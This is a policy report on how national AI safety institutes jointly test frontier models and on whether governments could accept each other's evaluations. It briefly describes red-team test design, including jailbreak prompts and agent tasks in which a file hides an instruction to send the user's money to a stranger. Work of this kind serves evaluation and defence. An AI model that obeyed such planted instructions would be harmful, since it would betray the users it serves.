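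The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the U.S. Department of Commerce hoped would help to avoid "a patchwork of global governance". But the members did not sign anything like the Common Criteria arrangement. In the network's 2024 mission statement, they call themselves "technical organisations". Statements of intent and mission statements do not normally create legal duties, and nothing in the published exercises suggests that a member must accept another's results.

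In December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's "evolving priorities". MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

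The new name may reflect less interest in safety, but it also describes the members' earlier work, since all three exercises were about how to measure. It also fits a division between assessment and appraisal, because institutes can agree on a measurement more easily than on whether a model is safe enough, which depends on how much risk a country accepts.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Staff met weekly and recorded the settings they chose. They also tried two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

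The table shows the scores published in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (% correct) | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics questions, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but their first results were 6.5 percentage points apart.

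To find out why, the institutes exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the text and to the limit on answer length. If the limit cuts the model off just before its last line, for example, a correct solution counts as wrong. Singapore then corrected its score.

The error had made the model look much worse than it was, with 10.1% of answers wrong instead of 3.8%. A fourth government that received only the 89.9% score would have needed the logs or a second institute's score to spot the error.

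The reading test produced a larger gap between the institutes' scores, which debugging could not close. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, to test whether a model makes one up. Answers get a higher F1 score if they contain the right words and few others. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions, though the Singaporeans added four examples. The Americans asked it to reason before answering and spent time improving detailed instructions. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one.

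Both scores are valid, but the British institute gave the model little help, while the American institute tried harder to elicit its ability. The institutes therefore reported a range of scores across different prompting strategies, much as an inclusive PICO lets each country find the comparison it needs.

The institutes acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy for the best models. On the mathematics test in particular, scores near 100% leave little room for results to differ, so the gaps could be wider on harder tests.

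For the third benchmark, the Americans alone tested the model in fourteen languages. It did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, and members discussing the results thought native speakers could help make the comparison fairer.

### Ten languages and many graders

The second exercise, in early 2025, followed that suggestion. Singapore and Japan led a test of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

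The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get a model to break its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and a third model graded the answers. People who knew each language then reviewed the grades. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. On average, reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

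The automated grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The Japanese institute published a breakdown for 800 answers, of which the reviewers rejected 111. The grader accepted 59 of those and rejected none that the reviewers had accepted. An institute using only the grader would have reported 6.5% of the answers as unacceptable, compared with 13.9% according to the reviewers.

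The grader's most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Errors that are always in the same direction are easier to handle than random ones, because a second institute can have people check only the answers the grader accepted.

But the human reviewers weren't a fixed standard either. The Japanese reviewers could see the automated grades while they worked, which may have influenced them. Only one person reviewed the Telugu answers. South Korea used four reviewers, who sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds when they looked at the same answer again.

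In one case, testers asked the model how a "rogue agent" might disable copyright protection. The model gave similar answers in English and French. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to help a criminal, but the French reviewer thought it was detailed enough.

Differences in national law caused other disagreements. One prompt, a request for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was meant as an attempt to violate copyright. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since January 2016, so the request was harmless there. The test score therefore included a legal judgment as well as a record of what the model did. The institutes could avoid this by recording only that the model reproduced the poem and letting each country decide whether that was a violation.

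Vij and colleagues found that when an English answer and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the answers themselves really did differ over 80% of the time. This gives some confidence in the comparison between languages despite these problems. It is weaker evidence that two institutes would grade the same answer alike, because usually only one institute reviewed each language.

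The British institute led a second strand, on hacking. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and on a much larger French benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks, and several members, including the United States, studied the logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the review was faster than in the pilot because this time the members agreed on prompts and software at the start. But because one institute ran all the tests, the members had no second score to help them catch a mistake like the one in Singapore's mathematics result.

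### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out a task. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States, and they used a version of Cybench that the American institute had prepared. A government can evidently reuse another's test software without any agreement between them.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained ambiguous requests, such as one to email someone who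 shares a name with other contacts.

France and Kenya contributed tasks, and members translated them and reviewed the results in their own languages. The reviewers judged that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the other in about 23%.

Two other models also graded the agents and disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. An agent leaves a long record of actions, which gives graders more to disagree about. For example, if an agent started on a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, human reviewers marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some automated graders passed it because it had not finished.

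People also disagreed about the tasks. They were unsure whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some reviewers forced every case into pass or fail, while others often marked cases as impossible to classify.

Even the summary figures vary. Canada's analysts put one agent's pass rate in English at 57.1%, and France's put it at 60%, apparently from the same runs. The gap is small, but it may have arisen just from treating the unclassifiable cases differently.

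Agents sometimes did less harm in Farsi than in English, but Canada's analysts found that this was often because the translated tools failed or the agents could not use them. A government that saw only the pass rate might have mistaken these failures for safe behavior. The analysts expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

#### Hacking tests and their settings

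In the hacking strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly available models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier tasks. They all started with ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed some settings while holding the others constant. They used a statistical model to estimate the effect of each setting and the uncertainty of each estimate.

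Most settings made little difference to the results. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the prompt or the removal of a single tool. This suggests that AI test results do not always depend heavily on the tester, although the institutes tried only a few variations on two models.

The temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter. In their main analysis, Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F almost unaffected. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, as does the summary on the UK AI Security Institute's website. A foreign institute that relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model. Institutes need to check shared reports for such errors as carefully as they check shared data.

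The advice on tokens is now out of date. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes, but Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might benefit from more tokens. The British institute's later tests with a cap of 50 million confirmed this. Tests run under an agreement that fixed the 2025 cap would now badly underestimate what some models can do.

The institutes also found faults in the tests. When they searched the logs of failed Intercode attempts, they found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this ruined four of the ten attempts at that task. A stronger model would probably have worked around many of these faults, but an institute that received only the scores would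 have attributed the failures to the models' limits.

The main analysis pools the runs from the three institutes, so it does not show how closely their scores agree when they use identical settings, which is what matters most for mutual recognition. The institutes could find this out with little extra work by publishing their baseline scores separately.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

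In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to check whether all participants in an exercise could have run the tests, as an outsider might assume. They made 29 records of what each institute did in each exercise, with none for the United States in the third. The report on the pilot names only the three institutes that led it, so the roles of the other seven are unknown.

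| Institute | Pilot, late 2024 | Languages and hacking, early 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis | Absent |
| Japan | Unknown | Led and ran models | Translated and reviewed |
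| Australia | Unknown | Ran its own tests | Ran its own tests |
| France | Unknown | Supplied a hacking benchmark, reviewed answers | Wrote tasks, ran its own tests |
| South Korea | Unknown | Translated and reviewed | Ran its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Commented on the hacking analysis | Ran hacking tests |
| Canada | Unknown | Translated and reviewed | Translated and reviewed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Reviewed answers | Wrote tasks, translated and reviewed |

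In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya's role did grow. Its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise, and in the third they also wrote ten fraud tasks. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and graded them within its own framework.

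Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation does not give an institute authority over it. They want each participant to lead at least one type of task, have direct access to the models, and keep the right to use the shared data and tools afterwards. They note that automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, though they concede that they cannot show from their records that the division of work caused this.

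One objection is that a joint evaluation is meant to divide the work. Only two agencies write each joint clinical assessment, which spares the others from doing so. Canada, a rich country, had a role much like Kenya's and may have preferred to work on languages. Adan and colleagues accept that readers cannot tell from the reports whether an institute chose its role or had it imposed, and that the reports may omit some roles. An institute can also use outside expertise. Australia drew on five outside research bodies and companies for the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

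The objection is right about the work involved but not about the access required. An agency that doubts a joint clinical assessment can have a few statisticians reanalyse the company's dossier, but an AI institute that doubts a test result has to run the model again. That takes computing power and, unless the model is openly available, the developer's consent. If the institute can't rerun the model, it can only trust the first tester or ignore the result.

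Adan and colleagues also recorded "recognition", meaning credit as an author or a named section in the report. Kenyan staff got this credit for the second and third exercises. The reports on the exercises include no case of one government formally recognizing another's results.

### Agreement on methods

In February 2026, the network published eight points of agreement in UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several match problems from the exercises. Evaluators should:

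- decide what a test is for before designing it
- fit the settings to that purpose, whether it is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- check the logs for faults and state how uncertain the results are
- consider different languages and cultures

A government could use such a list to decide whether a foreign report is good enough to rely on. But the points are so general that an institute could follow all of them and still choose 2.5 million tokens where another would choose 50 million.

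Members and industry representatives could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. HTA agencies struggled with the same problem, which EUnetHTA addressed with the HTA Core Model's fixed list of questions. The members and representatives also left open how much to disclose, since details that let a foreign institute repeat a dangerous test could help a criminal too.

By July 2026, the network had completed its first best-practice document, which members presented in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, improving elicitation step by step, and keeping logs and fixing faults. The document is meant for outside evaluators as well as governments. The members plan to work on agents next.

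Three institutes also published their own answers to open questions. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive details such as test questions about weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. France's institute suggests that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Singapore's institute discusses testing whole AI systems and not just the models inside them.

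The French advice applies to the network itself. Its members have agreed on much about how to test, but they have not said what any of them would do with another member's results.

### Joint tests before release

The American and British institutes have worked together more closely on commercial models. In late 2024, they tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on both. In September 2025, the two companies described further work in which both institutes had looked for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

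These tests were closer to a real decision than the network's exercises, because the developers could still change the models. Both governments sent their own testers, whose tests complemented each other, and the institutes could compare findings. This was valuable, but it is not evidence that either government would have relied on the other's tests alone.

### What the institutes accepted from each other

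The institutes shared raw data more fully than the other three things that one authority can take from another. In the pilot, they exchanged code and logs until they found the cause of a wrong score. In the third exercise, analysts from Canada, Kenya and South Korea studied records of hacking tests that other institutes had run. They shared more than members of the Common Criteria arrangement, who do not normally see each other's full technical reports.

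The members also accepted test results, but only for research. Most reviewed answers that Singapore had generated instead of repeating its runs. This carried little risk because no government had to defend a decision based on those answers.

The institutes also wrote joint reports, but these mostly assess the tests rather than the models, so they are weaker evidence that the institutes accept a shared assessment than they appear to be. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which of their two models got which score, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs, so a regulator could not have used either report to judge a product.

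The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not try to share decisions. In its account of the second exercise, the network warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or "appropriate for release". This was sensible for an experiment, and it means that the network has not attempted mutual recognition, rather than tried and failed.

Scale AI, a company that developed tests with the American institute, said developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. But a shared result would replace another test only if a second institute cancelled its own, and governments with a legal duty to evaluate models may not be free to do that.

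## What governments now require of frontier AI evaluations

Few governments are legally required to test frontier models themselves. Most AI laws require the developer to do the testing, and officials read what the developer sends them. A government could therefore usually rely on another country's tests without breaking its own law. A bigger obstacle to mutual recognition is that most governments do not yet make any decisions about frontier models that a shared evaluation could inform. The EU and China do, and a bill before the US Congress would have the United States do so too.

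The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed how prepared 24 countries were at the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and checking whether developers kept their promises. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The review, which had many Chinese contributors and a co-leader from Cambridge, relied on public information, so it may have missed agencies' private work.

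### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are applications with sensitive uses, such as identifying faces or ranking job applicants. General-purpose models underlie chatbots and many other applications. The strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

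Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attacking the models to find weaknesses. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that these duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Evidence from abroad is therefore normal, and an American company can test its model in California and report the results to Brussels. But the Act has no rule on how much weight to give a frontier model test that a foreign government ran or checked.

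The safety and security chapter of a code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

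The chapter also sets a standard for elicitation: testers must try about as hard as the people who might realistically misuse the model.

By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer normally needs outside evaluators as well, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one that passed, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code does not require these evaluators to be licensed or European.

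The developer does not have to wait for approval. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, and Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Depending on the findings, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

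This leaves the AI Office some room to rely on another government's tests. Suppose the British institute has tested a model's hacking ability at several token budgets, and the developer gives the office the full report. The office does not have to accept it. But if the report contains the information the office needs, the developer's information is no longer insufficient, and the office has less reason to repeat the tests.

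### The Digital Omnibus and foreign testing bodies

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarizes. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not postpone the duties for frontier models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the articles on systemic-risk models and on the Commission's own evaluations unchanged. It also confirms that following a code of practice does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

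The amendment did give the AI Office more to supervise. Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the office has been solely responsible for enforcing the Act on most applications, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

One new paragraph makes the AI Office responsible for testing some of these applications before they go on sale. It covers only high-risk systems that already need an outside assessment, so it is not a general requirement to test frontier models before release. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, currently need one. The Commission must delegate the tests to "notified bodies", the organizations that EU countries authorize to check high-risk systems.

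Article 39, the Act's clause on foreign testing bodies, does not help with frontier models either, because they do not need a certificate from a notified body. For high-risk systems, it allows a body outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent requirements. The foreign body would still have to test against EU rules, as under the 1998 EU–US agreement.

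### Voluntary testing in the United States

No US federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focuses its voluntary pre-release tests on national security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that added a second route. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

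The government can do little with the results. It can work with the developer to choose who gets the model early so that, for example, power companies or banks can fix their software before criminals have the same tool. But the order does not authorize the government to require a license or approval, or address foreign test results.

Classified tests are a poor basis for a shared evaluation because another government cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, and the tasks might reveal how the NSA works. The threshold for a covered frontier model is also narrow, and a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

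### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a developer ignores its own plan, but it cannot keep a model off the market because of a bad test result.

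SB 53 allows state officials to let developers follow equivalent federal rules on reporting safety incidents instead of California's. This limited form of recognition does not extend to evaluations or to foreign rules.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

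### The FRONTIER Act and licensed evaluators

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad AI law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it would have had CAISI's director license private evaluators. In July, they and four colleagues introduced the more focused FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under this bill, a new under secretary of commerce would issue the licenses instead.

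Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the need for a license depends on the developer's size and the type of review.

| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Does the reviewer need a license? | No | Yes |
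| Main question | Did the developer follow its own safety plan? | Are the plan and the developer's other precautions adequate? |

The largest developers would need both reviews. The licensed evaluator would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the evaluator would have seven days to report it. Such a rule could prevent the kind of delay Estonia experienced with its flawed identity cards, but the bill's reporting rules do not require the United States to warn other governments.

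An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and a foreign evaluation could be useful evidence at that hearing.

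However, the bill mixes assessment with appraisal. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might therefore have to weigh new medicines against some chance of a mass-casualty attack. A joint clinical assessment is not allowed to contain this kind of judgment. Another government might use the test results in an American report, but it would have to separate them from a verdict that depends on how Americans value the benefits.

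It would also need the full report, because the public version could leave out trade secrets and details that affect security. It helps that the evaluator would have to describe its methods and any limits on its access.

The bill's licensing rules do not mention foreign evaluators or foreign findings. A licensed evaluator could hire a specialist subcontractor that meets the same requirements on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The British institute could perhaps take part as a subcontractor, though a government agency may not want to answer to another country's regulator.

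The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Congress can prevent duplication among the states by overriding their laws, but no government can override another country's laws.

In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a rival AI bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In 2025 they had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing an advanced system without taking part. If it passed, private evaluators would matter less, and government testers would have to decide how to treat a British or Japanese report.

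### The United Kingdom and Asia

The British institute is one of the most experienced testers, but it tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot block a release, and the United Kingdom does not appear to have a general law requiring frontier developers to submit their models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, though the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

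Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but it has no penalties. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guidance on evaluation. Singapore also relies on voluntary testing, mainly through AI Verify, a government framework. Singapore and the United States have published a comparison of AI Verify with the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so a company that has followed one can see how much of the other it has covered. Neither government promised to accept the other's test results.

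China has the clearest decision point before release. Before a company can offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. A 2024 technical document explains how to test the service's answers. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions, testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include attacks on the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A European regulator could learn very little from a pass about whether the model can help a hacker.

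The table compares these arrangements. "No rule" means no clause appears to require the authority to accept or consider a foreign government's evaluation of a frontier model.

| | Who tests | What the tests should show | When | Power over the model | Foreign findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer, usually with outsiders; AI Office can test too | Systemic risks are acceptable | By release, then updates | Restrict or withdraw it | No rule |
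| US executive order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | How well the model can hack | Up to 30 days before partners get it | None | No rule |
| California | Developer | Catastrophic risks, under its own plan | By release | None, only penalties | No rule |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer | Similar to California | By release | None, only penalties | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer; licensed evaluator for the largest | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | At least every six months | Suspend or restrict it temporarily | No rule |
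| UK | Government institute, if the developer agrees | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Often before release | None | No rule |
| South Korea | Developer | Risks are under control | Throughout the model's life | Order corrections | No rule |
| Japan | Developer, voluntarily | Depends on the guidance used | No fixed time | None, only advice | No rule |
| Singapore | Developer, voluntarily | Depends on the tests chosen | No fixed time | None | No rule |
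| China | Developer or a hired tester; regulator checks | Answers are acceptable | Before public release | Refuse registration | No rule |

No government on this list is required even to give foreign evaluations due consideration. This also means most of them could start using such evaluations without changing their laws.

### Shared questions and different ones

The EU's code, California's law and the FRONTIER Act all address whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, contribute to a cyberattack, or escape human control. Of these three risks, the executive order covers only cyberattacks.

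Even these questions differ in detail. California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A separate provision covers a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with hacking. The FRONTIER Act adds help with cyber weapons. If a criminal used a model to write the software for an attack on a hospital but directed the attack personally, the case would fit the bill's definition much better than California's, assuming the harm was large enough.

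A test of the model working alone would therefore cover California's requirement but only part of the bill's. For the bill, testers would also have to measure how much the model helps a human hacker. One evaluation could include both tests, like an inclusive PICO.

Other questions appear in only one regime. Among these rules, only the EU's code treats harmful manipulation as a separate risk that every signatory must examine, and only China sets a pass rate for politically acceptable answers. Neither the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks nor the NSA's classified threshold has a close equivalent elsewhere.

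*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* suggests that governments could standardize evaluations even if these are voluntary in some countries and compulsory in others. This is plausible for the three recurring questions, where a voluntary British test and a compulsory European one could use the same tasks. For manipulation or political content, governments would first have to agree on what counts as harm.

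The regimes also cover different models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of the one in California, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act, so a model between the two thresholds would face the EU's evaluation duties but not the others'. The difference matters less for the most advanced models, which should exceed both thresholds.

### Licensing an evaluator and accepting its findings

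Accreditation is an official finding that a laboratory is competent to carry out a certain type of test. Recognition means that an authority accepts the laboratory's results. If the EU and Japan both accredited the same laboratory in Singapore, each would know that its staff could run a hacking test properly. Japan could still refuse to use a report written for the EU and ask the laboratory to repeat the test.

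Licenses under the FRONTIER Act would be a form of accreditation. An applicant would submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods. The under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An evaluator would lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. It could also lose the license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

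But the under secretary could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a licensed evaluator's findings. The American government would not have to accept every report from its own licensed evaluators, so it is unlikely to promise more to those licensed abroad.

The EU's Digital Omnibus makes accreditation easier for bodies that check high-risk AI systems by letting those that work under several EU product laws apply once for authorization. Each authorization specifies the types of AI system the body may assess, which is sensible because a laboratory that is good at testing face recognition may lack expertise in hacking.

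An EU authorization would not count as an American license, or vice versa. A laboratory that wanted to assess biometric systems for the EU and frontier developers under the FRONTIER Act would have to meet both sets of requirements, and each government would decide separately which of the laboratory's findings to use.

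## A joint assessment of a frontier AI model, worked through

Governments may or may not gain from using each other's AI evaluations, depending on the arrangement. Earlier attempts to share evidence or decisions had very mixed results.

| Arrangement | What countries had to accept | Who checked the evaluators | What a country could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine approvals, 1975–1995 | Nothing | Other national agencies, case by case | Any approval | Agencies objected to almost every application |
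| Medicine approvals, since 1995 | Another country's approval | Other national agencies, then the EMA's committee | Approvals that pose a "potential serious risk to public health" | Few formal disputes, but much duplicate checking |
| Chemical safety studies, since 1981 | Study data | National monitoring bodies, which foreign inspectors visit | Conclusions from the data | Estimated savings of over €309 million a year |
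| EU–US electrical safety, 1998 | Foreign laboratories' certificates | European authorities on paper, but OSHA insisted on its own visits | In practice, laboratories OSHA had not reviewed | Never in operation |
| EU–US factory inspections, 1998 | Factual findings | The importing side | Individual reports, with reasons | Unused until 2017, then in operation |
| Computer security certificates, since 2000 | Certificates | National certification bodies | Certificates for classified uses, and most deeper evaluations | Members narrowed recognition in 2014 |
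| EUnetHTA, 2006–2023 | Nothing | Other agencies in the network | The whole report | Agencies used the reports but often repeated the work |
| Joint clinical assessments, since 2025 | Nothing, but they must consider the report | Other agencies | Any finding | Six reports by December 2026, little evidence of national use |
| Joint AI tests, since 2024 | Nothing | The participating institutes | Any result | Institutes found errors but based no decisions on the results |

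Sharing assessments worked best when countries accepted the shared facts, such as liver damage in a rat study or mould in a factory, and drew their own conclusions. Leaving the conclusions to each country is not enough by itself. EUnetHTA did this, and agencies still redid its work because reports came late or compared a medicine with the wrong treatment.

For AI, governments would have to agree on the questions before testing began and receive the report before making a decision. They would also need a way to check a testing institute once and then rely on its later work. A government should be free to reject a finding but should have to explain why, since objections that are easy to make can become routine, as they did for medicines before 1995.

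The institute that relies on a foreign test also has to gain something from doing so, as the FDA did and OSHA did not. A short-staffed AI institute might gladly skip its own hacking test and spend the month on biological risks.

Nine cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. The cases differ in many ways at once, and governments probably tried recognition where they expected it to be easy.

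### Existing proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The organization would check whether a country had adopted minimum safety rules and could enforce them. Certified countries would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

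Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries mainly because domestic regulators would keep dealing with the developers. This makes it harder for rival states to learn trade secrets, allows a quick response to violations, and lets each government choose how to meet the rules. A country too small to have its own regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues include the penalties because, according to research they cite, treaties are more likely to work if they affect trade.

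This resembles the FDA's assessment of European inspectorates and could solve the problem of checking evaluators. But Canada could not use a certificate that Japan regulates AI properly to determine whether a particular model helps hackers. Trager and colleagues also mention a stricter precedent, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which has its testing bodies review each other and forbids countries to repeat a test. EU governments rejected a similar ban for medicines.

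In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. It would set common safeguards and monitor individual companies and data centres. Belfield thinks his proposal differs from Trager's only in degree. Governments would want proof that others were not undercutting them, and would get access to advanced chips in return for taking part.

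Belfield also describes a more modest way to begin. If the AI institutes agreed on the best steps for testing a certain risk, and each put those steps into its domestic rules, they would have created a standard. Institutes could then specialize, with one working on biological risks, for example, and another on how models work internally. Belfield's larger plan assumes that training a frontier model will continue to need huge, visible data centres, and would be much weaker if that changed.

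*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposes three tiers of membership for the existing network. Core members would have votes and full access to shared resources, and would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members would see selected material, and observers such as companies could join particular projects. This would let the network grow without giving every new member its most sensitive files. Sharing test results would also inform countries whose institutes could not access a model. Under the proposal, the network would not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a normative question.

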